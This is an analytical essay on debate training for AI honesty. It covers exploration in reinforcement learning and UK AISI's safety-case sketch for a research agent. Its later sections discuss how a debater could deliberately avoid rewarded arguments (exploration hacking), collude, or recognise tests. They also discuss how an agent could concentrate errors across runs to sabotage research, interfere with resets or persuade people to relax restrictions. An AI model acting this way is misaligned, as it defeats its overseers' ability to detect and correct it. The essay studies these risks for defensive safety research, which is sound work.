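In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated with its reasoning turned off and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B gave one-word verdicts. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean). Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet got right at least once in eight attempts but no more than 60% of the time, so correct answers were never rare, as in the training experiments.

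Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, accuracy fell even as the proposer won more often. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this fall, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further on both the puzzles and the programming problems. On the Lean proofs, a critic raised accuracy but a rebuttal lowered it. On programming and puzzles, but not on proofs, debate also beat a proposer given a comparable amount of extra thinking.

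Choosing the best of ten critiques made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. This may be partly because the ordinary critic is already strong, since the search averages its effect over all 50 critiques. In a follow-up analysis, this averaging helped a lot. Favouring the harshest critiques added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

The averages also hide differences between questions. Optimising the critic helped on 5 of the 10 programming questions, where it made the critic more likely to find an input on which the code failed. On another question, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and optimisation lowered accuracy.

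One of the published critiques shows why winning isn't a reliable sign of honesty. The proposer's code used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. A strong critique used a tree with three points in a line as a counterexample. The formula gives 6 for that tree, and the critique put the right answer at 4. The proposer's win rate was zero against this critique, compared with 0.59 against a weaker one. The formula is wrong for that tree, but the right answer is 5, because the walk starts in the middle, takes one step to reach an end, and needs four more on average to reach the other end. The critique was right that the solution was wrong but miscalculated the answer, so a developer who counted winning critiques of wrong solutions as honest would overestimate p0.

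### What a failed search rules out

Arcadia Alignment claims that success under this kind of search is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work. It is clearly not sufficient, because the search treats each question separately and so can't reproduce a model learning one exploit that works on almost every problem, as Kenton and colleagues' Alice did. A proposer in training also has time to learn what a fixed critic misses, which may explain why a fixed critic was enough in the search but fixed critics didn't improve on the single-player baseline in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs.

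The claim of necessity is harder to defend. Best-of-20 can make a strategy at most 20 times more likely, because the strategy has to appear among the 20 samples. If a winning strategy appears in 1 in 10,000 samples, best-of-20 raises that to at most 0.2%. The chance that it appears at all in 28 pools of 50 solutions, 1,400 in total, is only 13%.

Training repeats the selection. If the model learns to imitate the selected samples exactly after each round of best-of-20, the strategy's probability rises to 0.2%, 3.9%, 55% and almost 100% over four rounds, which is equivalent to taking the best of 160,000 samples from the original model. Each round needs enough debates for the strategy to appear, and progress is much faster if the same strategy works on many questions. Under these conditions, training finds a strategy that the search would have missed.

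Small gains can compound in the same way. The confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a modest benefit from optimising the critic, and Arcadia Alignment calls its results on this point inconclusive. It suggests in its notes that the direction of a trend should carry over to training better than its size does, and predicting direction is a more defensible use of the method. If accuracy clearly falls as the proposer wins more, training against the same judge will probably lower accuracy too. But a flat result on 28 questions is weak evidence that training would fail.

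The search is also better at finding exploits than at showing that a model cannot reach honest arguments. Arcadia Alignment argues that the search applies enough pressure because win rates rise by more than 20 points and exploits already appear at best-of-10. Both results are about strategies that a model samples at least once in every few dozen attempts.

### Optimisation pressure in image debates

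A more recent version of Irving and colleagues' pixel experiment removes the exploration problem, because the agents search for their best moves instead of learning them. The judge is a small neural network that sees 4 of an image's 36 cells. In consultancy, one agent names what the image shows and chooses all 4 cells, while in debate an opponent chooses 2 of them.

The experimenters varied the pressure with quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the available moves by value and picks at random from the top fraction q. This limits each move's probability to at most 1/q times what it would be under random choice, a safeguard similar to the one in InferenceTimePessimism.

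When the judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and then frozen, consultancy became less accurate as pressure increased, losing 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six versions of the image datasets. Debate stayed within 4 points of its starting accuracy, and at full pressure it beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But with no pressure, both methods pick the answer the judge favours on average over all possible sets of four cells. At matched pressure, debate was never more than 2.9 points more accurate than this baseline.

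The experimenters then trained each judge on the plays that its own protocol produced and let it see the agents' answers. On handwritten digits, judges were right 94.4% of the time with consultancy, about 93% to 94% with two-turn debate, and 88% to 89% with four-turn debate. The online research agenda *my personal research agenda version 1* reports that in another handwritten-digit experiment, debate recovered about 95% of the reference accuracy and consultancy about 90%. Which protocol does better may therefore depend on details of the setup.

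In both the language-model search and the pixel experiment with a frozen judge, most of the benefit came from averaging a noisy judge's outputs over many critiques or selections of evidence. The opponent mainly stopped the other side from exploiting unusual cases. This might not hold for harder questions, because a few random lines from a book will rarely answer a question about its plot, whereas a few random cells often reveal which digit an image shows.

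The pixel experiment also showed that one rule removes the agents' incentive to be informative. Under this rule, the opponent may name the same answer as the first agent before either reveals any cells, and the payoff is then zero whatever they reveal. A judge that saw only the cells was then right about 58% of the time, no better than with random cells. The agents had found their best strategies, so more exploration would not have helped.

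### Whether training adds strategies or sharpens existing ones

If honest arguments are rare, it matters whether reinforcement learning can find strategies that the base model almost never samples. Yue and colleagues argue that current methods mostly make a model more reliable at what it could already do. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition maths problems, rewarding answers that matched an answer key, and tested it on 821 others.

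| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made single attempts much more accurate, but given 256 attempts, the model could solve slightly fewer problems than before training. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families, in programming and in visual reasoning. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

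The loss at large k is not inevitable. After step 150, accuracy on the training problems kept rising quickly while accuracy on new ones barely improved, so overfitting may account for some of the later decline. Reinforce++, another algorithm that Yue and colleagues tested, ended about half a point above the base model at k = 256 on all three problem sets. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed.

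The results of *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) fit the sharpening view for strategies that are already fairly common. The paper examined 29 grade-school maths problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next word, but solved after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But its average success rate on them was 23.5%, so these results can't show what happens to a strategy that the model initially uses once in a million samples.

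In the *What Broke & Why* runs, success within 4 to 16 attempts rose by about five points after training, but success within 64 fell. The trained model probably stopped solving problems that the base model solved only once in several dozen attempts. If debate training has the same effect, it could improve common arguments but lose the unusual rebuttal needed against a new kind of lie.

The main objection to these experiments is that they used too little training or the wrong problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports the view that long enough training on unfamiliar tasks leads models to new solutions. The survey concludes that the effect depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a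 curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also offers some support for longer training. When the researchers restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A softmax gives every word some probability, so no text is strictly outside the base model's distribution. This weakens an argument, described in the survey, that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities because it never introduces word choices outside that distribution. The practical question is how improbable a solution can be before training fails to find it.

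*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) credits training with a few decisions that the base model would not make. Even a few such decisions can make a solution so rare that the usual sampling tests will probably miss it. If a solution needs three decisions, each of which the base model makes 5% of the time, it appears on average once in 8,000 attempts and has about a 3% chance of appearing in 256 attempts.

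Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, more clearly expanded what the model could reach. The distilled model beat its base model at every k they tested. This is consistent with demonstrations being valuable in prover–verifier training, but someone still has to supply them. Debate training needs only sharpening if an honest argument already appears once in a few hundred debates.

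### Rewarding unfamiliar arguments

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to sample more varied responses. The method represents each response as a vector h, the average of the model's internal activations over the text. The response's novelty is hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is a small multiple λ of the identity matrix plus the sum of vvᵀ over the vectors v of earlier responses. If responses of the same kind share a unit vector and different kinds have orthogonal vectors, a kind that has appeared m times has a novelty of 1/(λ + m). With λ = 1, novelty falls from 1 for a new kind of response to 0.1 after nine appearances.

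They first used this measure to choose which responses to check from a large pool written by a model. The algorithm repeatedly picks the response least like those already picked. On four maths and programming tasks, this made checking over 50% more efficient for Qwen-2.5-14B than picking at random. On the hardest arithmetic puzzles, another model needed about a third as many checks. The benefit depended on the quality of the model's internal representations, and the weakest models gained nothing or did worse.

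Novelty selection reduces the number of checks needed but not the number of samples, the same distinction Foster and colleagues drew between verdicts and samples. In debate, a critic might produce one honest refutation among 1,000 critiques. If the judge can score only 50 of them, random selection has a 5% chance of including the refutation. Novelty selection could include it far more often, provided the model represents it differently from the other critiques.

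Tuyls and colleagues then added the novelty score to the reward during training. The resulting model solved as many AIME problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with GRPO alone did in 256. The bonus also prevented the loss in performance at large k, with a limited drop in performance at small k. The trained model's responses were less likely under the base model than the GRPO model's were, which suggests that training did more than sharpen the base model. But Tuyls and colleagues say that common training algorithms make no progress when the initial model almost never produces a rewarded response.

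No published work appears to have tested this bonus in debate training. Tuyls and colleagues used rewards that a program could verify, and they left other rewards and the risk of reward hacking to future work. With a fallible judge, the bonus would also encourage new kinds of bluff.

The bonus ranges from 0 to 1 before the developer multiplies it by a chosen weight. In prover–estimator debate with ρ = 2 and six levels, the guaranteed reward gap for honesty is 1/128. Any weight above about 0.008 could therefore make an unfamiliar dishonest argument more rewarding than a familiar honest one, unless the developer reduces the weight before training ends.

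## How safety-case sketches use the exploration assumption

A developer who wants to use a debate-trained system has to turn theorems, training results and sampling tests into a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe in a particular deployment context. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The developer also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and explains why they are not a concern.

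Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched a safety case for debate training. A sketch lays out the argument before all the evidence exists, so researchers can see what is missing. Earlier sketches for AI systems relied mostly on evaluations of behaviour, while this one relies mainly on theory about training. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong case from it with current techniques.

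The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre. One run would replace one to two weeks of human work. Debate training should make the agent honest, and the developers keep training it while they use it.

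Exploration matters most for the claim that training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to any other policy. Buhl and colleagues divide this into three subclaims:

- an efficient pair of models at such an equilibrium exists;
- training has converged to a local equilibrium, where nearby policies offer neither debater an improvement;
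- this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

### From a plateau to a global equilibrium

The subclaim about existence has the best support. Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof that Bob needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved a bound on Bob's size for prover–estimator debate, although their proof gives no practical way to find Bob.

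To check for local convergence, the developer would look for diminishing returns from training and check that the outputs seem roughly reasonable. Diminishing returns, such as a plateau in win rates, are weak evidence that the debaters have no better strategies to find. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a run has reached a global equilibrium. If 95% of runs that reach one plateau, and so do 90% of runs that don't, then seeing a plateau raises that chance only to 51%.

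Average reward can also stay flat in a zero-sum game while both debaters improve, so the developer has to test them against saved opponents, as Kenton and colleagues did.

A commenter on the forum version published by UK AISI raised the opposite problem. The commenter expects debaters to keep improving with more training, so returns might never flatten. The developer would then need another way to decide when the debaters are good enough.

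The step from a local to a global equilibrium is the hardest to support. Buhl and colleagues first need to show that training could find a global equilibrium in a realistic amount of time. Their evidence is that algorithms can compute equilibria of tabular Stackelberg games in polynomial, and even linear, time. They call this evidence weak because debate is not a tabular game.

It is very weak evidence, because the running time is measured against the size of the table. If Alice and Bob each send a single 100-bit message, there are about 10^60 possible exchanges, and filling in the table requires a verdict on each one. Buhl and colleagues describe an ideal procedure that expands every argument and counterargument and has a judge consider each branch. Debate is attractive because it should give the same answers without judging every branch, so an algorithm that needs the full table doesn't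 help.

They also give a reason to expect slow training. Some of a model's knowledge may rest on heuristics learned from many examples, and turning that knowledge into a deductive argument could take a very large tree of subclaims.

### The blank evidence box

Even if training can find a global equilibrium, it might stop somewhere else. Buhl and colleagues claim the main danger is exploration hacking, where a debater deliberately avoids a rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. They call this claim "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank.

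The safety-case sketch mentions two other dangers. Gradient descent might get stuck in a local minimum, and the sketch offers no good evidence against this. A model might also use knowledge of its training process to manipulate the updates (gradient hacking). The sketch assumes that a system that is not extremely superhuman couldn't do this.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that exploration hacking is a possible failure mode of reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable language models. It is therefore reasonable to guard against exploration hacking, but filling the blank box would require evidence that other failures matter less.

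A model can miss a rare strategy without having a motive to, as the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed. The forum commenter also warned that ordinary exploration might fail because the number of possible debates grows exponentially with their length. The safety case should therefore address unintentional gaps in exploration separately from deliberate ones.

Buhl and colleagues ask for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters are not forgoing substantial reward from strategies they haven't tried. Such a guarantee would cover unintentional gaps in exploration as well as deliberate avoidance, which is the danger Buhl and colleagues emphasise. They don't know how to get one, and they call this "a major gap".

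An advantage of this approach is that the developer doesn't have to define or detect scheming. As one of the sketch's authors explained in a reply about collusion, if Bob deliberately ignores a flaw in Alice's argument, he could have earned more by pointing it out. Showing that he had no better option would therefore be evidence against collusion.

This reasoning assumes that the judge rewards Bob for pointing out real flaws. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration may not improve outcomes if the reward is bad. If the judge favours long critiques, for example, an exploration guarantee would show only that Bob had found the best way to exploit the judge.

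### What zero sightings in n debates can show

The simplest check is to freeze the debaters, run many debates and look for the missing strategy. If the strategy never appears in n independent debates, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its sampling probability is below about 3/n, by the same formula used for the wait for an honest argument.

This doesn't measure how much reward the debater is forgoing. Suppose a missing critique would raise Bob's win rate from 40% to 90%. After 10,000 debates without it, the developer knows that it adds at most 0.00015 to his current average reward, but it would add 0.5 if he used it every time. After a million debates, the bound on its current contribution is a hundred times smaller, while the potential gain is still 0.5. Whether Bob is at equilibrium depends on the potential gain.

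The bound can cover every better critique, provided the judge can identify them. If none of 10,000 sampled critiques wins more than 60% of repeated judge votes, the probability of sampling one that would is below about 3 in 10,000. But this bound is an average over questions. If 1% of the questions require an unusual refutation, only about 100 of the sampled critiques address those questions, and the bound for them weakens to about 3%.

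The bound also applies only to the conditions in which the developer collected the debates, and it doesn't show whether the debater is deliberately avoiding an argument or is unable to make it. In either case, the developer needs information from outside the current policy to find out what reward the missing argument would receive.

### Six ways to look for forgone reward

Buhl and colleagues list six early ideas for obtaining exploration guarantees and expect that new methods for examining a model's internals will be necessary.

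| Idea | What it would measure | Deliberate avoidance | Innocent lack of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration predictor | How much reward further exploration would probably add | Only if it resembles cases in the predictor's training data | Yes, for gaps like those in its training data |
| Best-of-n sampling from a trusted model | How much reward another model can find by sampling | Yes, within the trusted model's reach | Yes, within the same reach |
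| Heuristic explanations | Whether the network's internals fit an equilibrium or a failure to explore | Possibly | Probably not, if the model never learned the strategy |
| Perturbation analysis | Whether some change in the training data would raise reward unusually fast | Possibly | Only for strategies close to the current policy |
| Model organisms | How well countermeasures work on models built to avoid strategies | Indirectly | No |
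| Further training of Bob | Whether a better Bob can lower a frozen Alice's reward | Only if the new Bob doesn't avoid the same strategy | Only if the new Bob samples the missing strategy |

A developer would train a second model, the exploration predictor, to predict the returns to further exploration. UK AISI's call for research, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, presents this as a way to spread out the computation that sampling-based estimates require. The predictor's accuracy is limited by its training examples. Suppose the developer labels them by continuing each search for 100 times as long. If finding a better strategy takes 10,000 times as long, the extended search will usually miss it, so the developer will label the case as having nothing left to find, and the predictor will learn to treat such cases as finished.

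**Best-of-n sampling from a trusted model** is the most practical of the six. A trusted model is one the developer believes is not holding back. If one of its samples contains a better argument than the trained debater's, the debater is forgoing reward, whether or not it is doing so deliberately. The developer could test whether it is deliberate by checking if the debater uses the argument outside training.

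Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because the trusted model will often be less capable than the debater and may be unable to produce the arguments that matter most. Buhl and colleagues therefore describe the result as a lower bound on the exploration that more training should achieve.

**Heuristic explanations** are formal accounts of why a network behaves as it does, but they give less certainty than a proof. Such an account might reveal a mechanism that detects training and suppresses an argument. A gap that exists because the model never learned a rebuttal is harder to find this way, since the weights need not contain any trace of the rebuttal or of how the judge would score it.

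**Perturbation analysis.** Singular learning theory studies how the shape of the loss around a trained network affects learning. Buhl and colleagues hope to use it to identify extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), a talk on the institute's plans, describes a related idea, which is to check whether performance that appears to have converged is robust to changes in the weights.

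Small changes can easily miss a rare strategy. In the softmax example, increasing a strategy's score by 1 raises its probability from one in a million to 2.7 in a million. With a reward gap of 0.5, average reward rises by less than a millionth of a point. The score would have to increase by about 14 to make the strategy as common as all the others combined. The analysis would work better if the strategy were suppressed by a simple mechanism that a small change could switch off. Pfau said his team was still "pretty far from such results".

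Researchers build model organisms, which are models with a known problem, to test remedies. If a remedy reliably makes such models explore, a developer could argue that exploration hacking is unlikely in the real system. UK AISI suggests testing several methods, including rewarding the policy for staying random and limiting how far it moves from the base model. Such a limit could also hold back an honest strategy that starts out rare.

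If a remedy worked on all 20 models in a study, the failure rate for similar models could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A system that learned to avoid strategies without anyone intending it might also differ from models that researchers built to avoid them. Success on these models wouldn't show whether the real system misses strategies for other reasons.

According to Buhl and colleagues, if further training of Bob doesn't reduce a frozen Alice's reward much, this is evidence that she was not exploration hacking. But this test can only uncover better strategies for Bob. Suppose Alice's usual argument earns 0.2 against every Bob, while an argument she never tries would earn 0.8. Further training of Bob leaves her reward at 0.2, so she passes the test even though she could earn 0.6 more. To look for the argument she never tries, the developer has to freeze Bob and train Alice.

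The new Bob may also miss the same rebuttals as the old one. If their shared base model writes the necessary rebuttal once in a million critiques, there is about a 90% chance that ten separate runs of 10,000 critiques each will all miss it. If the base model deliberately avoids the rebuttal, every copy may do the same. Starting from a different base model, or adding critiques written by people, would make the new search more independent of the old one.

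Buhl and colleagues also discuss "eliciting bad contexts", or finding inputs that would make a model answer differently. If a debater names a flaw in one context but ignores it in a similar training debate, that is evidence that the debater is avoiding the flaw deliberately. Pfau suggested that searching for such inputs efficiently would require access to the model's internals. The method can't elicit a refutation that the model can't produce in any context.

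### How strong the guarantee must be

The forum commenter argued that a universal solution to exploration hacking would be almost as hard as alignment itself. Suppose a model knows a password that the developer can check but could never guess. A universal solution would have to make the model reveal it, which is close to making the model share everything it knows that people can verify. The commenter thought practical methods could handle some cases at some levels of capability.

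Buhl and colleagues require only that the debaters use knowledge that would earn them substantially more reward in this particular game, which is less than a universal solution. A hidden password that is irrelevant to the debate therefore doesn't matter.

But in prover–estimator debate, the tolerance implied by "substantially" has to be very small. In the earlier example, honest play guarantees Alice only 1/128 of a point (about 0.008), so a guarantee that neither debater is forgoing more than 0.01 points could hold even if she answered every question wrongly. None of the six ideas comes with an estimate of the tolerance it could achieve.

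A protocol with a larger reward gap between honest and dishonest play would make it easier to check that the debaters have finished learning. If honest play earned 0.2 points more than dishonest play, a developer who could rule out further gains above 0.1 points would learn something useful. A smaller gap would require a more precise check.

### Errors in low-stakes use

The safety case tolerates some errors because it covers only low-stakes deployment, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage. A deployment is low-stakes if L · k is small compared with everything at stake, where L is the largest loss a single decision can cause compared with the best alternative, and k is the number of decisions made before the next retraining.

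The developer also continues debate training during deployment, which Buhl and colleagues call online training. Every answer or action is subject to debate, and the developer regularly updates the model using the same reward as before. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, would be at most on the order of L · k · √T. Debate training allows an error rate of ε even at equilibrium, so Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on the order of

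L · k · √T + L · ε · T.

The first term is the cost of adapting with a delay, and the second is the cost of the errors that remain at equilibrium.

If a missing strategy is the only way to expose a certain kind of error, ε is no longer the right error rate. Suppose the system would be wrong on 1% of questions at equilibrium, but 5% of questions need a refutation that Bob never samples, and the system gets all of those wrong. If it is wrong on 1% of the rest, its total error rate is 5.95%. With L = 1 and k = 10, ignoring constants, the terms are:

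| Decisions, T | Cost of delay, L · k · √T | Error cost at 1% | Error cost at 5.95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 595 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 59,500 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,950,000 |

The average loss per decision from delay shrinks as the deployment continues, while the average loss from errors stays the same. Over a long deployment, the missing refutation therefore accounts for most of the loss in this example.

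Online training doesn't automatically fix this, because it relies on the same kind of debate. If Bob never produces the refutation, the judge will keep rewarding the wrong answer. More debates give Bob more chances to sample a refutation that Bob has missed unintentionally, but there is no reason to expect them to produce one that Bob is deliberately avoiding.

Repeating the final check has the same weakness. Buhl and colleagues propose training a checker to debate each research paper several times, and using the paper only if it passes every time. If a flawed paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing five in a row would be 1 in 100,000. But if the critic never samples the relevant objection, the paper may pass all five, so the checker needs its own exploration guarantee.

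### From errors to sabotage

Buhl and colleagues connect the error rate to harm by estimating how many bad actions an agent would need for successful sabotage and how many it could take in one run. They treat each error as if the agent had chosen it to do the most damage.

Suppose sabotage takes 30 bad actions in a run of 1,000. If errors occur independently at a rate of 1%, about one run in five million will contain 30 or more. If the missing refutation raises the error rate to 5.95%, a run will contain about 60 errors on average, and almost every run will contain at least 30. A modest increase in the error rate can therefore remove nearly all of the safety margin.

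The assumption that errors are independent matters as much as the error rate. In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced system could choose where its errors fall. At an average error rate of 1%, 100 runs of 1,000 actions can contain 1,000 errors. Sabotage would be extremely unlikely if the agent spread these errors randomly, but it could instead concentrate them by putting 30 in each of 33 runs. A safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, or evidence that the agent can't coordinate across runs. Resetting the data centre is supposed to prevent such coordination, but Buhl and colleagues recognise that the agent might interfere with the reset.

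Some sabotage might not reduce a model's reward. Pfau gave the example of a research assistant whose answers all look reasonable but never mention one promising direction. If several answers would earn the same reward, the assistant can choose the one that suits its own aims. UK AISI calls this the exploitable search problem. Even a perfect exploration guarantee would not solve it, because the assistant would already be getting the highest possible reward.

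In the forum discussion, a co-author called the low-stakes claim the sketch's weakest part. The agent might persuade people to relax the restrictions or interfere with online training inside the data centre. Either could increase L or k, in which case the bound would no longer describe the real deployment.

### Why high-stakes use needs more

In a high-stakes setting, a single wrong decision can cause severe harm, and retraining afterwards is too late. Average regret is the wrong measure here because even a 1% error rate leaves only a 37% chance of getting all of 100 independent decisions right.

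A 99% chance of no errors in 1,000 decisions requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, supporting this directly would take about 300,000 independent test answers without an error, on questions that resemble those in deployment and whose answers someone can verify. An agent that behaves differently when the stakes are real could still pass every test and then fail on the first important decision.

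Buhl and colleagues suggest applying something like online training to candidate actions before the system carries one out. Generating many candidates might then reduce the risk further. If each had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, all three of a set of three would be harmful only one time in a million, although the developer would still need a way to select a safe one. A shared blind spot undermines this too, because the same objection could be missing from the debates about all three.

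They also hope that methods for eliciting bad contexts would make training data more closely resemble deployment. They think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when judging the most serious errors, so the errors that remain would be mostly harmless. This may be true of accidental errors, but an agent looking for a harmful action that people would approve could search for exceptions. A high-stakes safety case therefore needs evidence about the worst remaining errors as well as the average error rate.

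### The research programme since the sketch

UK AISI planned to combine what it calls asymptotic guarantees with separate evidence that training converges. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a process meets a specification given enough resources, such as training time and good human judgments. In its May 2025 agenda, the institute acknowledges that it still needs "some reason to believe that converged training implies game equilibria". Standard learning theory can show convergence close to an optimum for convex problems, but training a neural network is not convex.

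UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund, in July 2025. The project's open problems, listed in UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, include detecting whether a model is stuck in a local minimum and maintaining a low error rate during deployment. Another is whether some learning rate for debate training guarantees convergence to an honest equilibrium. A learning rate alone can't guarantee this if training never samples the honest argument.

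In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and a total of £27 million in funding. Of the three projects it describes, the closest to the convergence problem is by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. They are studying an optimiser whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict which solution training reaches. A developer would still have to check whether another solution would earn more reward, since training can converge predictably to a poor one.

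Another grant could help with the exploration tests. Researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) are studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them. A debater that can recognise an exploration test might use an argument during the test and still avoid it during training.

UK AISI said in February that it would open applications for another round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The work already funded may produce an exploration guarantee, but none of these announcements reports one.

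### Safety evidence that avoids convergence claims

A developer can also collect evidence that doesn't depend on whether training reached an equilibrium. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. Such a result is directly relevant to the threat in the debate sketch, and it would count in a model's favour however its developer had trained it.

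Such tests also have a coverage problem, because they may not include the situations in which a model would choose sabotage. Even under the tested conditions, if 1,000 independent trials contain no sabotage, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Behavioural tests and exploration guarantees can support each other, but a developer shouldn't treat them as independent if the same model could recognise both as tests.

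*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a way to control the system's decisions during deployment. Several overseers evaluate possible actions, and a calibration rule adjusts how cautious the system is. The long-run loss rate converges to a target the developer chooses, even if an adversary selects the situations. The developer doesn't have to show that the underlying model reached an equilibrium or explored enough.

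The guarantee instead assumes that sufficiently cautious settings eventually eliminate harmful actions. Calibration also needs reliable information about losses, which is hard to get on the questions debate is supposed to help with, because a wrong answer may look right to everyone who checks it. A target loss rate of 1% still permits about 10,000 losses in a million decisions, so this guarantee also suits low-stakes uses better than those where a single error is unacceptable.
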